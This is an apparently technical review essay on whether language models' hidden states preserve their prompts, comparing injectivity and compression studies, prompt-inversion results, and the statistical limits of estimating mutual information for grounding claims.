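Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether language models discard information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a model's internal state preserves the whole prompt. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) reports that training is a form of lossy compression and follows the two phases that Tishby's group described in 2017.

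Both studies concern decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. These models compute a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that state.

### The injectivity theorem

Let r(s; θ) be the final-layer state at the last token of a prompt s, where θ stands for the network's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and components that are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly around every point. The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and training takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability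 one,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all pairs of prompts at once. If X is the prompt and T its last-token state, T determines X, so H(X|T) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(X). This is the same result as for the small tanh networks of 2017.

The proof uses the fact that an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, suppose a single neuron with weight w receives either 1 or 2 as input. With tanh, the outputs tanh(w) and tanh(2w) are equal only at w = 0, and a randomly drawn weight has zero probability of being exactly 0. ReLU is not analytic, because it has a kink at zero, and it outputs 0 for both inputs whenever w is negative, so half of all possible weights make the two inputs indistinguishable.

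Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between a transformer's last states for them as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so if even one choice of weights makes it nonzero, the weights that give both prompts the same last state have measure zero. To find such a choice when the last tokens differ, they use weights that pass the last token's embedding (the numbers that represent it at the input) straight through. If the last tokens match, they set an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, to focus on the first mismatch. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give the same last state to at least one pair also have measure zero.

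Training could undo this only by moving a region of positive volume onto that set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient step can stretch and bend regions of weight space but can't flatten them to zero volume. The result holds for any choice of training batches, even one made by an adversary.

Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The assumption that a model's components are analytic is realistic, since all 18 models in the paper's survey use analytic activation functions.

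### Collision tests and prompt recovery

The theorem guarantees that the states differ but not by how much, so Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distances. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code through six models and compared all 5 billion pairs of last-token states. No two states coincided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary the size of Gemma 3's, this gives 343 billion pairs, and again no two states coincided.

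The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from its hidden states, working from left to right. After recovering the first t − 1 tokens, it runs candidates for the next token through the network and keeps the one whose state matches the observed state. For a prompt of T tokens, this takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, and usually far fewer, because the algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

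SIPIT needs the states at all positions. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

### Pre-training as lossy compression

Conklin and colleagues studied OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released copies saved during training. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through successive copies of the 7-billion-parameter model and estimated how much information a hidden state carries about the input, which they call complexity, and about the text that follows, which they call expressivity. Because almost every long context occurs only once, they replaced the full input with a label, either the current token or the last two, three or four tokens. They labelled the following text in the same way.

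Early in training, expressivity and complexity both rose. As the model's prediction error began to level off, complexity fell, and the ratio of expressivity to complexity moved towards 1, the value Conklin and colleagues treat as optimal compression. During this second phase, expressivity held steady when the labels were single tokens but fell when they were three or four tokens long.

The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model never compressed much and drifted slowly away from the optimum. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress a given body of data. In the Pythia family, however, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding at the end of training. Conklin and colleagues attribute the difference to data, since the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion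 tokens and the small OLMo2 model on 4 trillion.

They then compared 47 finished models with their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following:

| Estimated quantity | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

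The last row shows how well the states distinguish answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected. The correlations are substantial, but the 47 models are not independent cases, because models from the same family share data and training methods.

### What the estimator measures

If the states determine the prompt, they also determine its last token and its last three tokens. The exact information they carry about each of these labels then equals the label's entropy, which is the same before, during and after training. The exact preference information is likewise the same for all 47 models, because every model's final state determines the text the raters judged. The differences Conklin and colleagues found must therefore come from something other than a difference in exact information.

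Their estimator comes from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It has four steps:

1. Scale every hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 random directions.
3. Give each state a probability for each of the 100 directions, with higher probabilities for directions closer to its own.
4. Average these probabilities over all states and compute the entropy of the result. Do the same for the states that share a label, and subtract the average entropy within labels from the overall entropy.

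The study divides the result by log 100, the largest possible entropy, and averages over layers.

Before the division and averaging, the estimate equals the mutual information between the label and one of the 100 directions, drawn at random with the probabilities from step 3. The direction depends on the label only through the state, so by the data-processing inequality the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the state. Binning also gives a lower bound. The estimate can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the highest token-level complexity among the finished models was 0.15 of that maximum, about 1 bit.

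A small example shows how the estimate can fall while the exact information stays constant. Two equally common tokens, A and B, have states in a plane. The only reference directions are east and west, and angles are measured from east. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, has a temperature of 0.5.

| Angles of A and B | Lengths | Distance between states | Estimate (bits) | Exact information (bits) |
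|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 180° | 1 and 1 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 80° and 100° | 10 and 10 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 90° and 90° | 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate falls by more than 90% from the first row to the second, even though the states move farther apart. In the third row, the states differ only in length, which the estimator's first step removes.

The estimate can also fall because a model represents more of its input. If the states for "bank" in texts about rivers move away from those in texts about money, the directions for that token spread out, and the measured information about the token falls. This probably explains part of the fall, since Conklin and colleagues found that in better models a smaller share of the measured information is about the current token and a larger share is about the tokens before it. It can't explain all of it, because complexity also fell when the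 labels covered three or four tokens.

So the two studies are compatible. Conklin and colleagues say that their method considers only angles and does not estimate the true entropy of the states. They found a real change in how states are arranged, and "lossy" describes the estimator's coarse summary of those states. Nikolaou and colleagues saw a similar combination in GPT-2 Small when they added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. From the first layer to the last, the smallest distance between the resulting states rose from 1.85 to 4.64, while the number of dimensions the states effectively occupied fell from 20.8 to 16.4.

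In the compression study, an expressivity-to-complexity ratio near 1 also doesn't prove that compression is optimal. By the data-processing inequality, a state can't carry more information about the following text than about the whole preceding text, but this limit doesn't apply when the current token stands in for the preceding text. In texts such as "red blue red blue", with the two colours chosen independently, a state whose direction depends only on the next colour has high expressivity and zero complexity, so the ratio can exceed 1. Some of the four-token estimates did cross the supposed bound, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data. The ratio is still useful for comparing models.

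### Finite precision, quantization and noise

The injectivity theorem assumes real numbers, but computers store a limited number of bits. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some of those prompts must share a state. But nearly all prompts of that length are meaningless strings, so this doesn't show that any two real documents share a state.

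Barbero, Banino and colleagues had earlier identified prompts that are especially hard to separate, in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). They proved that, if information about position fades with distance, the model's states for a sequence and for the same sequence with its last token repeated get closer as the sequence grows. Eventually the difference is too small for bf16, a common 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. They linked this to failures in Gemini 1.5, then a leading Google model. When asked for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in ordinary data fit the same pattern. They were nearly identical pieces of code that differed in the number of line breaks at the end, though their states were still clearly separate.

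Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, calculates how coarsely a set of states can be rounded while staying distinct. If m is the smallest distance between any two states, they stay distinct as long as each moves by less than m/2. Rounding each of d coordinates to a grid of step δ moves a state by at most δ√d/2, so no two states collide if δ < m/√d. With 4,096 coordinates and a smallest distance of 0.62, the guarantee requires a step below about 0.01.

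In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits, but found 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. These results are compatible because rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose states can still take finely spaced values. Von Strauss instead rounded the states themselves after the network had run, so the 1,713 collisions show that information was lost in the rounded copies, not in the model's own computation.

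Finite precision also weakens the part of the proof about training. Von Strauss extends that part to other smooth training methods, including the widely used Adam, but only for weights that are real numbers. Stored weights can take only finitely many values, and common practices such as clipping large gradients also fall outside the proof. For actual models, the evidence that training preserves injectivity is therefore that tests have found no collisions.

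Random noise can reduce the exact information below H(X), as it did in the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens. Researchers have to measure how much noise they can add before a model's answers get worse, and most of the evidence comes from privacy research.

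### How well later methods recover prompts

In split inference, a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the server could reconstruct the prompt from the states after the fifth layer. The method adjusts a set of artificial embeddings until they produce the observed states, then replaces each with the nearest real token. It recovered more than 98% of the tokens across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The lowest recovery rate was about 92%, on the smallest Falcon3 model.

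Fan and colleagues then added noise to the states of the smallest Qwen3 model. On general questions, 94.5% of the reconstructed tokens were still correct at a noise variance of 0.1. At a variance of 1, only 3.6% were correct, but the model's own answers had also collapsed. Tokens were harder to recover from deeper layers. With half of each state's values set to zero, the share of correct tokens fell from 99.8% after two layers to 77.7% after seven.

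Less powerful methods recover less from the same kind of state. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a simple learned attacker recovered about 59% of tokens after two layers, in a test with only 221 samples. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports that a gradient method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. Allowing more search steps and candidate tokens raised this to 97.5%. Most of the errors were in common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT recovered every prompt in a shared set of 100, so the gradient method's remaining failures came from its search rather than from missing information.

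Failing to recover a prompt doesn't show that the model didn't use it. Fan and colleagues designed a defence that changes the model's internal states in directions chosen to mislead reconstruction while preserving the output. In one example, the reconstructed prompt was gibberish, but the model still gave a sensible answer to the original question of why some people enjoy being scared.

### Retention as evidence of grounding

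Nikolaou and colleagues write that last-token states "faithfully encode the full input". This is correct in the sense of their theorem, but it doesn't show that the model's answer is faithful to that input. Suppose a developer trains a model on examples in which the answer always contradicts the supplied document. The theorem holds for any training data, so this model's last state still determines the document completely. The same is true of a model that repeats the user's hint and ignores the document.

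An untrained network also retains its input, even though its output is close to random. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and found that the distances between the states of the closest prompts, relative to the size of the states, stayed near their initial value throughout training. Retaining the source is therefore not evidence of grounding, because trained, untrained and unfaithful models all do it.

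Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but their last states remained distinct, with a minimum distance of 6.2 in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each state therefore still identified its passage, even though the passage made no difference to the predicted word.

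Conklin and colleagues' estimates vary between models, so they avoid this problem. But, like mutual information itself, they would not show whether a model swaps success and failure.

Injectivity is more useful for judging claims that a model has discarded something. A company can't assume that stored hidden states are anonymous just because they are no longer text. The theorem also counts against any claim that a transformer has erased a user's hint, unless the model adds noise or coarsely rounds its internal values.

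## How much mutual information a finite sample can certify

The injectivity theorem gives the information between a prompt and a hidden state without measurement. No such theorem covers the information between a document and a model's answer, so developers must estimate it from examples. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that examples alone can certify only a small amount of information.

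Their theorem concerns any procedure B that turns N independent samples of (X, Y) into a number. Suppose that, whatever the distribution of X and Y, this number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Such a procedure is a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound. Then for every distribution and every N ≥ 50, with probability at least 0.96,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5, in nats.

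| Samples | ln N | 2 ln N + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats (10 bits) | 18.8 nats (27 bits) |
| 1 million | 13.8 nats (20 bits) | 32.6 nats (47 bits) |
| 1 billion | 20.7 nats (30 bits) | 46.4 nats (67 bits) |

A paragraph of 130 tokens at 2 nats per token carries 260 nats of information. Certifying that an answer shares that much information with its source would require more than 10⁵⁵ samples with any estimator.

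Small amounts of mutual information are much easier to certify. In the drug-trial example, suppose a developer picks test documents so that half report success, and 800 of 1,000 answers match. The true match rate is then at least about 77% with 99% confidence. By Fano's inequality, the mutual information is therefore at least 0.22 bits, compared with a true value of 0.278. The theorem is an obstacle only for claims that an answer reflects a source in detail.

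### Why a larger bound would be unsafe

A simplified version of the proof uses a fixed list. Suppose a tester has N pairs of documents and answers. In an alternative world, a program samples a list of 50N² pairs from the original distribution in advance, then picks entries from that list at random. Someone who knows the document can learn at most which entry the program picked, so the mutual information in this world is at most ln(50N²), or about 2 ln N + 3.9 nats.

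Unless the program picks the same entry twice, its samples look exactly like N samples from the original distribution. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of picks, and each pair coincides with probability 1/(50N²), so the chance of any repeat is below 1%. A distribution-free lower bound must also be valid for the list, so it must stay below 2 ln N + 3.9 on nearly all samples from the list, and therefore on nearly all samples from the original distribution.

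McAllester and Stratos prove a related limit for the KL divergence D(P‖Q), even when the tester knows P completely and only has to sample from Q. They replace Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every event at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, none of the N samples comes from the P part of the mixture, and the tester sees no sign of it. A safe lower bound can therefore exceed ln N on only a small share of samples.

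The same difficulty arises for entropy. Certifying that news articles have high entropy requires showing that no possible predictor could predict them well. McAllester and Stratos remark that lower bounds on entropy would amount to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence".

A tester who controls the source can avoid the limit. Suppose the tester inserts a random 20-digit number into each of 1,000 documents and asks the model to report it. The number has 66.4 bits of entropy by construction, so the tester doesn't have to rule out that the source draws from a hidden list. If the model copies the number correctly 970 times, the true error rate is below 5% with 99% confidence, and Fano's inequality gives at least 62 bits of mutual information. This is more than twice the theorem's limit for 1,000 samples from an unknown distribution. However, the result shows only that the model can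 copy a number, and is little evidence of how it handles the document's argument.

### Neural estimators

Most papers report an estimate without a guarantee. The usual method trains a network called a critic, f(x, y), to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled pairs, in which each document is matched with another document's answer.

The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the critic to maximize

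(average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs).

With exact averages, this quantity never exceeds the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information for the best critic. With samples, the second average is hard to estimate because it depends on shuffled pairs that happen to look real. If the mutual information is 20 nats, these turn up about once in e²⁰, or 485 million, shuffled pairs. A sample without them makes the second average too small and the estimate too large. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) therefore notes that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

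Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that even with the best critic, the variance of the estimate from n shuffled pairs is at least about (eᴵ − 1)/n for large n, where I is the true mutual information in nats. Keeping the variance at 1 takes about 22,000 shuffled pairs at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. The MINE paper had claimed a much milder sample requirement. McAllester and Stratos traced this to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the variable being averaged. Here that variable is eᶠ, whose range grows exponentially with the range of the critic f.

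The contrastive bound, also called InfoNCE, turns estimation into a multiple-choice test. The critic scores a document against K answers, one of which is the real one, and the estimate is the average of

ln [ e^f(real pair) / (mean of eᶠ over all K pairs) ].

Poole and colleagues proved that the expected value of the InfoNCE estimate is a lower bound on mutual information. The estimate can't exceed ln K, where K is the number of pairs whose scores are averaged in the denominator. The real pair is one of them and all scores are positive, so the average is at least 1/K of the real pair's score, which is the numerator. With K = 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits.

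A contrastive score near the ceiling can therefore reflect very little information about the document. If each of 128 documents concerns a different drug, the drug's name is enough to identify the right document, and a summary that names the drug but gets every result wrong scores as well as an accurate one. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in training. Networks that learn by maximizing such bounds often capture only a few features of an image, because a few are enough to distinguish it from a random sample of others.

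McAllester and Stratos propose a third method, which estimates H(X) and H(X|Y) separately and subtracts. One model learns to predict X alone, and another learns to predict X given Y. Each model's average prediction loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and ordinary sampling measures that loss well. But the difference between the two upper bounds is not a bound in either direction, because error in the model of X alone raises the estimate and error in the model of X given Y lowers it.

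They compared the methods on 128-dimensional normal variables, using batches of 128 samples. The figures are in nats.

| True value | MINE | Contrastive bound | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The difference of entropies is clearly the most accurate, but McAllester and Stratos chose every estimator's settings by comparing its output with the true value, which nobody can do on real data. On pairs of related news articles, the method estimated 120 bits of mutual information. On shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, it gave −2.4 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The theorem limits any distribution-free bound to 39 bits for a training set of roughly 68,000 articles, so no such bound could certify the 120-bit estimate, though it may well be about right.

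### Do estimates obey the data-processing inequality?

Song and Ermon proposed three tests for estimates of mutual information that don't require knowing the true value. The estimate should be zero for independent variables. Processing the data should not increase the estimate, and adding a processed copy of data already included should not change it. The estimate for two independent copies of a pair should be twice the estimate for one.

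They ran the tests on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They hid the lower part of each image and estimated how much information the visible rows carried about the whole. No method passed all three tests. Adding a redundant, more heavily masked copy should have had no effect, but it changed MINE's estimates on MNIST. A method that models the probabilities of the images themselves passed the doubling test almost perfectly, but failed to give zero for independent images.

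All the critic-based methods failed the doubling test unless very few rows were visible. As more rows became visible, the ratio that should have been 2 moved towards 1. An estimator with this fault, if used to score grounding, could give about the same score to an answer that conveys two unrelated documents as to one that conveys only one of them.

Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, caps eᶠ in MINE's second term. The cap reduced the variance by almost two orders of magnitude in one comparison, but it can also make the second term too small, which pushes the estimate above the true value. *DEMI* (2020) repeated the tests on MNIST and found that most methods behaved well when rows were added or copied. The exception was SMILE without the cap, whose estimates varied too much. Because some estimators fail these tests, a paper that combines the data-processing inequality with neural estimates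 should check that the estimates obey the inequality.

### When estimates are accurate

Estimation works much better when the dependence between X and Y is simple, even if X and Y themselves are not. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits through ten hidden dimensions. Their procedure recovered almost exactly 4 bits from just 256 samples.

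The procedure stops training when the critic's score on held-out data peaks, and reports the score on the training data at that point. It then repeats the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the results follow a straight line, it extends the line to an infinite sample. Otherwise, it reports failure. On pairs of noisy MNIST images that shared only the digit's identity, it estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, against a true value of about 3.3.

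With 4 bits spread over 100 hidden dimensions, the method found only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples, and it did worse with 500 dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues also warn that if the critic is too limited, an estimate can be unreliable even when the line is straight. A model's yes-or-no verdict probably depends on its source in a simple enough way for this method, but a summary that reports dozens of independent facts probably does not.

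None of this conflicts with the theorem. Four bits is 2.8 nats, well below the 16 nats the theorem allows for 256 samples. The accuracy also depends on an assumption about the data, while the theorem covers procedures that work without assumptions about the data.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators and found "no universal winner". Methods based on distances between neighbouring samples did best in low dimensions. Estimators based on diffusion models did best when mutual information was high, but they needed the most data.

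One diffusion estimator, MINDE-C, estimated about 100 nats of mutual information between normally distributed variables with 64 dimensions, where the true value was 128. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to be uniformly distributed, the estimate fell to about 50. The rescaling is invertible, so the true value was still 128. Another version, MINDE-J, was off by about 4 nats on image features that shared no information.

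The benchmark also reveals problems that changing the estimator cannot fix. If X and Y are normal with correlation ρ, their mutual information is I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²). When I is large, a small error in ρ produces an error about e²ᴵ times as large in the estimate of I. At ρ = 0.999999, which is within about one rounding error of 1 for common 32-bit numbers, the formula gives 6.56 nats. The estimates in the low-dimensional tests levelled off at about that value.

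High variance can also come from the data. Suppose a model replies "I cannot answer" to 99% of documents and gives a detailed answer to the other 1%, each carrying 100 nats about its document. The mutual information is about 1.06 nats, but a single document's contribution has a standard deviation of 10.4 nats. Even a tester who could calculate every contribution exactly would need about 10,800 documents for a standard error of 0.1 nats. With 100 documents, the tester has a 37% chance of seeing no detailed answers.

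Some of these difficulties have partial remedies. The critic-based estimators in the benchmark failed on raw CIFAR-10 images but were nearly perfect on features that a separate network had extracted from them. Like binning, compressing the data first keeps a lower bound valid, because it can only remove information. For text, which consists of discrete tokens, *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) proposes a diffusion-style method that stayed accurate as the number of dimensions and categories grew. Those tests used variables built from independent components, so they don't show how accurate it would be on prose.

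### Lower bounds for dependence, upper bounds for its absence

If X is the source, E the model's written explanation and A the answer, a lower bound on I(X;A) can support the claim that the answer depends on the source. Claiming that information from the source reaches the answer only through the explanation requires an upper bound showing that I(X;A|E) is close to zero.

The fixed list also shows why samples alone can't give an upper bound in general. Suppose documents and answers are independent, and each is long enough to be practically unique. In a fixed list of such pairs, each document determines its answer, so the mutual information is the logarithm of the list's length. Yet if the list is long enough, samples drawn from it still look independent. The list's length is limited only by the number of possible documents and answers, so samples can't certify an upper bound below the one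 set by that limit.

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives a general method for bounding a quantity in one direction. The smallest value of the quantity among all distributions statistically compatible with the sample is a valid lower bound. For mutual information, the largest value is useless as an upper bound, because the compatible distributions include uniform distributions over long lists of distinct pairs, whose mutual information can be very large.

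The exception is when the variables have a small, known set of possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) constructs intervals with both a lower and an upper end when X and Y each take finitely many known values. With too few samples, the upper end is no tighter than the logarithm of the number of values. A few thousand documents are enough for the four cells of the drug-trial table, but no realistic number is enough for free text.

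Estimators that tend to underestimate mutual information are especially risky for claims that nothing bypasses an explanation, because they can miss a dependence that exists. Abdelaleem and colleagues regard modest underestimation as a minor concern, but their reason is that the serious mistake in science is to report a dependence that doesn't exist. Poole and colleagues criticize earlier methods that tried to remove dependence by minimizing a lower bound on mutual information. Such a bound can fall because the critic no longer detects the dependence, even though it remains.

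Conditioning on the explanation makes it hard even to detect dependence. Long explanations almost never repeat, so a tester sees one answer per explanation and can't tell whether a different source would have changed it. Shah and Peters proved a general version of this for continuous variables in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the answer A depends on the source X only through the explanation E. When A also depends on X in another way, the test still raises the alarm at most 5% of the time, so it is no better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time.

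In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) shows that every test of conditional independence has almost no power against some kinds of dependence, even when its false-alarm rate has to be low only in the long run, separately for each distribution. But Sutherland also constructs a test whose probability of detecting dependence above a threshold chosen in advance approaches one as the sample grows. The result doesn't give the number of samples needed for a particular model.

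Useful tests therefore need assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several, including that the distributions are smooth and that the distribution of one variable given the explanation is known. A language model's developer often has this kind of knowledge.

### Using the model's own probabilities

Multiplying a language model's probabilities for the successive tokens of an output gives the exact probability p(y|x) of output y given prompt x. Poole and colleagues show that this is enough for an upper bound:

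I(X;Y) ≤ average over x of D(p(y|x) ‖ q(y)),

where q is any distribution over outputs that does not depend on x. The bound exceeds the true value by exactly D(p(y)‖q(y)), so it is tight when q is close to the overall distribution of outputs.

Setting q to the average of the model's probabilities over the other documents in a sample gives an upper bound on the mutual information. Including the document itself in the average gives a lower bound from the same calculations. For the model that reads 80% of trial documents correctly, the lower and upper bounds have expected values of 0.14 and 0.60 bits with two documents, and 0.275 and 0.281 bits with 100. The true value is 0.278 bits. The lower bound can't exceed ln K for K documents, and when the information is large, the upper bound can be far too high. Knowing the model's probabilities doesn't overcome the limit on lower bounds, because the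 documents could still come from a fixed list.

For the claim about explanations, the corresponding bound is

I(X;A|E) ≤ average of D(p(A|X,E) ‖ q(A|E)).

q can be the same model's prediction when it sees the explanation but not the source. If adding the source hardly changes the predicted answer, little information reaches the answer from the source without passing through the explanation. This guarantee is informative because a model whose answers often depend on something in the source that the explanation leaves out would fail the test.

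The average divergence still comes from a sample of prompts, and its precision depends on how large a single divergence can be. If q gives every possible answer a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, no divergence exceeds 10 nats. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.14 nats for 10,000 prompts at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.02 nats takes about 460,000 prompts. Without a minimum probability, one prompt in a million could have a divergence large enough to dominate the average, and the sample would probably miss it. The guarantee also covers only prompts from the distribution that was sampled.

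The probabilities must be those of the system people use, including any settings that change how it samples tokens. If the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every trace it could have written, which is impractical to calculate. The bound on I(X;A|E) doesn't require this sum when E is the complete trace, because the calculation conditions on the trace the model wrote.

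### Channels with known noise

A developer can also make the conditional distribution known by adding noise inside the system. *CLUB* (2020) gives an upper bound on mutual information when one conditional distribution is known. It extends the bound to cases where neither is known by replacing the unknown distribution with a learned model, but the result may no longer be an upper bound if that model is poor.

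With known noise, a developer can obtain a guarantee without any test data. Suppose a component passes 64 numbers to the rest of the model, restricts each to between −c and c, and adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Taking q to be normal with variance 1 + c² in Poole and colleagues' bound gives at most

64 × ½ ln(1 + c²) nats

for every possible distribution of inputs. At c = 0.1, this is 0.46 bits. If the component is the only route by which an evenly balanced yes-or-no hint can reach the answer, Fano's inequality implies that anyone trying to recover the hint from the answer will be wrong at least 12% of the time. At c = 0.01, at most 0.005 bits get through, and the error rate is at least 46%, close to guessing.

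## Information a model contains and information it uses

A language model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its prompt states the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* describes such errors as a gap between the information a model has and the information it uses. Let V be the value the model should report, W the prompt, H the hidden state just before the answer, and Y the answer, chosen from a fixed list of candidates. These variables form a Markov chain V → W → H → Y. The available information is I(V;H) and the used information is I(V;Y). By the data-processing inequality, the ratio of used to available information lies between 0 and 1, and a low ratio is supposed to mean that the model had the answer but failed to use it.

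### Errors on questions the prompt answers

The researchers tested small open models on prompts that assigned a value to one key, such as KEY1 = [apple], and then a different value to a second key, such as KEY2 = [banana]. Filler text followed each assignment, and the prompt ended with a question about the value of KEY1. In the main tests, the filler also contained repeated copies of the wrong value. Each question had about 50 candidate answers, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

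With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right candidate first in 25.5% of 800 trials. To test whether its hidden state still contained the right value when it failed, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only weighted sums of the numbers in the state. On trials where the model had answered with a wrong candidate, the probe recovered the right value 74% of the time from the final layer, 8% from a middle layer, and 2% from the embedding layer, which is no better than chance.

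With 1,024 tokens of filler before the question, the model answered none of 400 questions correctly. Restating the correct pairing every 128 tokens in the filler raised this to 399. On a harder task, which asks for the first of several values given to the same key, restatement raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 0.3% to 91.5% at 1,024 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%, because the model had mostly stopped answering with a candidate.

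Fano's inequality converts these accuracies into lower bounds on the information used. With 50 equally likely candidates and an error rate of 74.5%, the used information is at least ln 50 − h(0.745) − 0.745 ln 49 = 0.445 nats, out of a maximum of ln 50 = 3.912 nats.

### Why the ratio depends only on the output

In these tasks the prompt determines the right value, and the last hidden state determines the prompt by the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. The available information is therefore H(V), or 3.912 nats, for every model the theorem covers, including an untrained model and one trained to give wrong answers.

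The available information is already at its maximum, so the ratio is the used information divided by a constant. Two models that give the same answers have the same ratio, even if one has clearly computed the right value by its final layer and the other never located it. Restating the pairing also can't increase the available information, although the paper suggests that it does.

Used information can be positive even when the model never gives a correct answer. Like any mutual information, it is unchanged by relabelling, so a model that consistently swapped the candidates would have the full 3.912 nats and get every question wrong. Also, Y is the highest-scoring candidate, which isn't always what the model writes. In one test, where the filler was a single token repeated 1,024 times, Qwen2.5-3B never wrote any of the 50 candidates. The right one still scored highest in 24.9% of trials, which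 implies at least 0.43 nats of used information.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity theorem from the hidden state to the full list of next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding. Those probabilities also determine the prompt, so the information is lost only when the software picks a single token. Every time the model made an error on these tasks, its probabilities therefore still contained the right value in Shannon's sense, whatever caused the error.

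### Decay with distance requires noise

Accuracy in the main tests fell as the filler grew longer. The researchers explain this with a stronger form of the data-processing inequality. The contraction coefficient α of a processing step is the largest fraction of the KL divergence between two input distributions that can remain after the step. After k steps, at most α₁ × α₂ × … × αₖ of the original information remains. If every coefficient were 0.99, at most about 0.003% would remain after 1,024 steps.

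But a deterministic step has a coefficient of 1 unless it gives the same output for every input. If two inputs have different outputs, any two distributions over just those inputs are exactly as far apart after the step as before it. A transformer adds no noise while it processes a prompt, so every coefficient is 1 and the bound allows all the information to survive. Attention also lets the last position read the line with KEY1 directly, so the signal doesn't have to pass from token to token and fade along the way.

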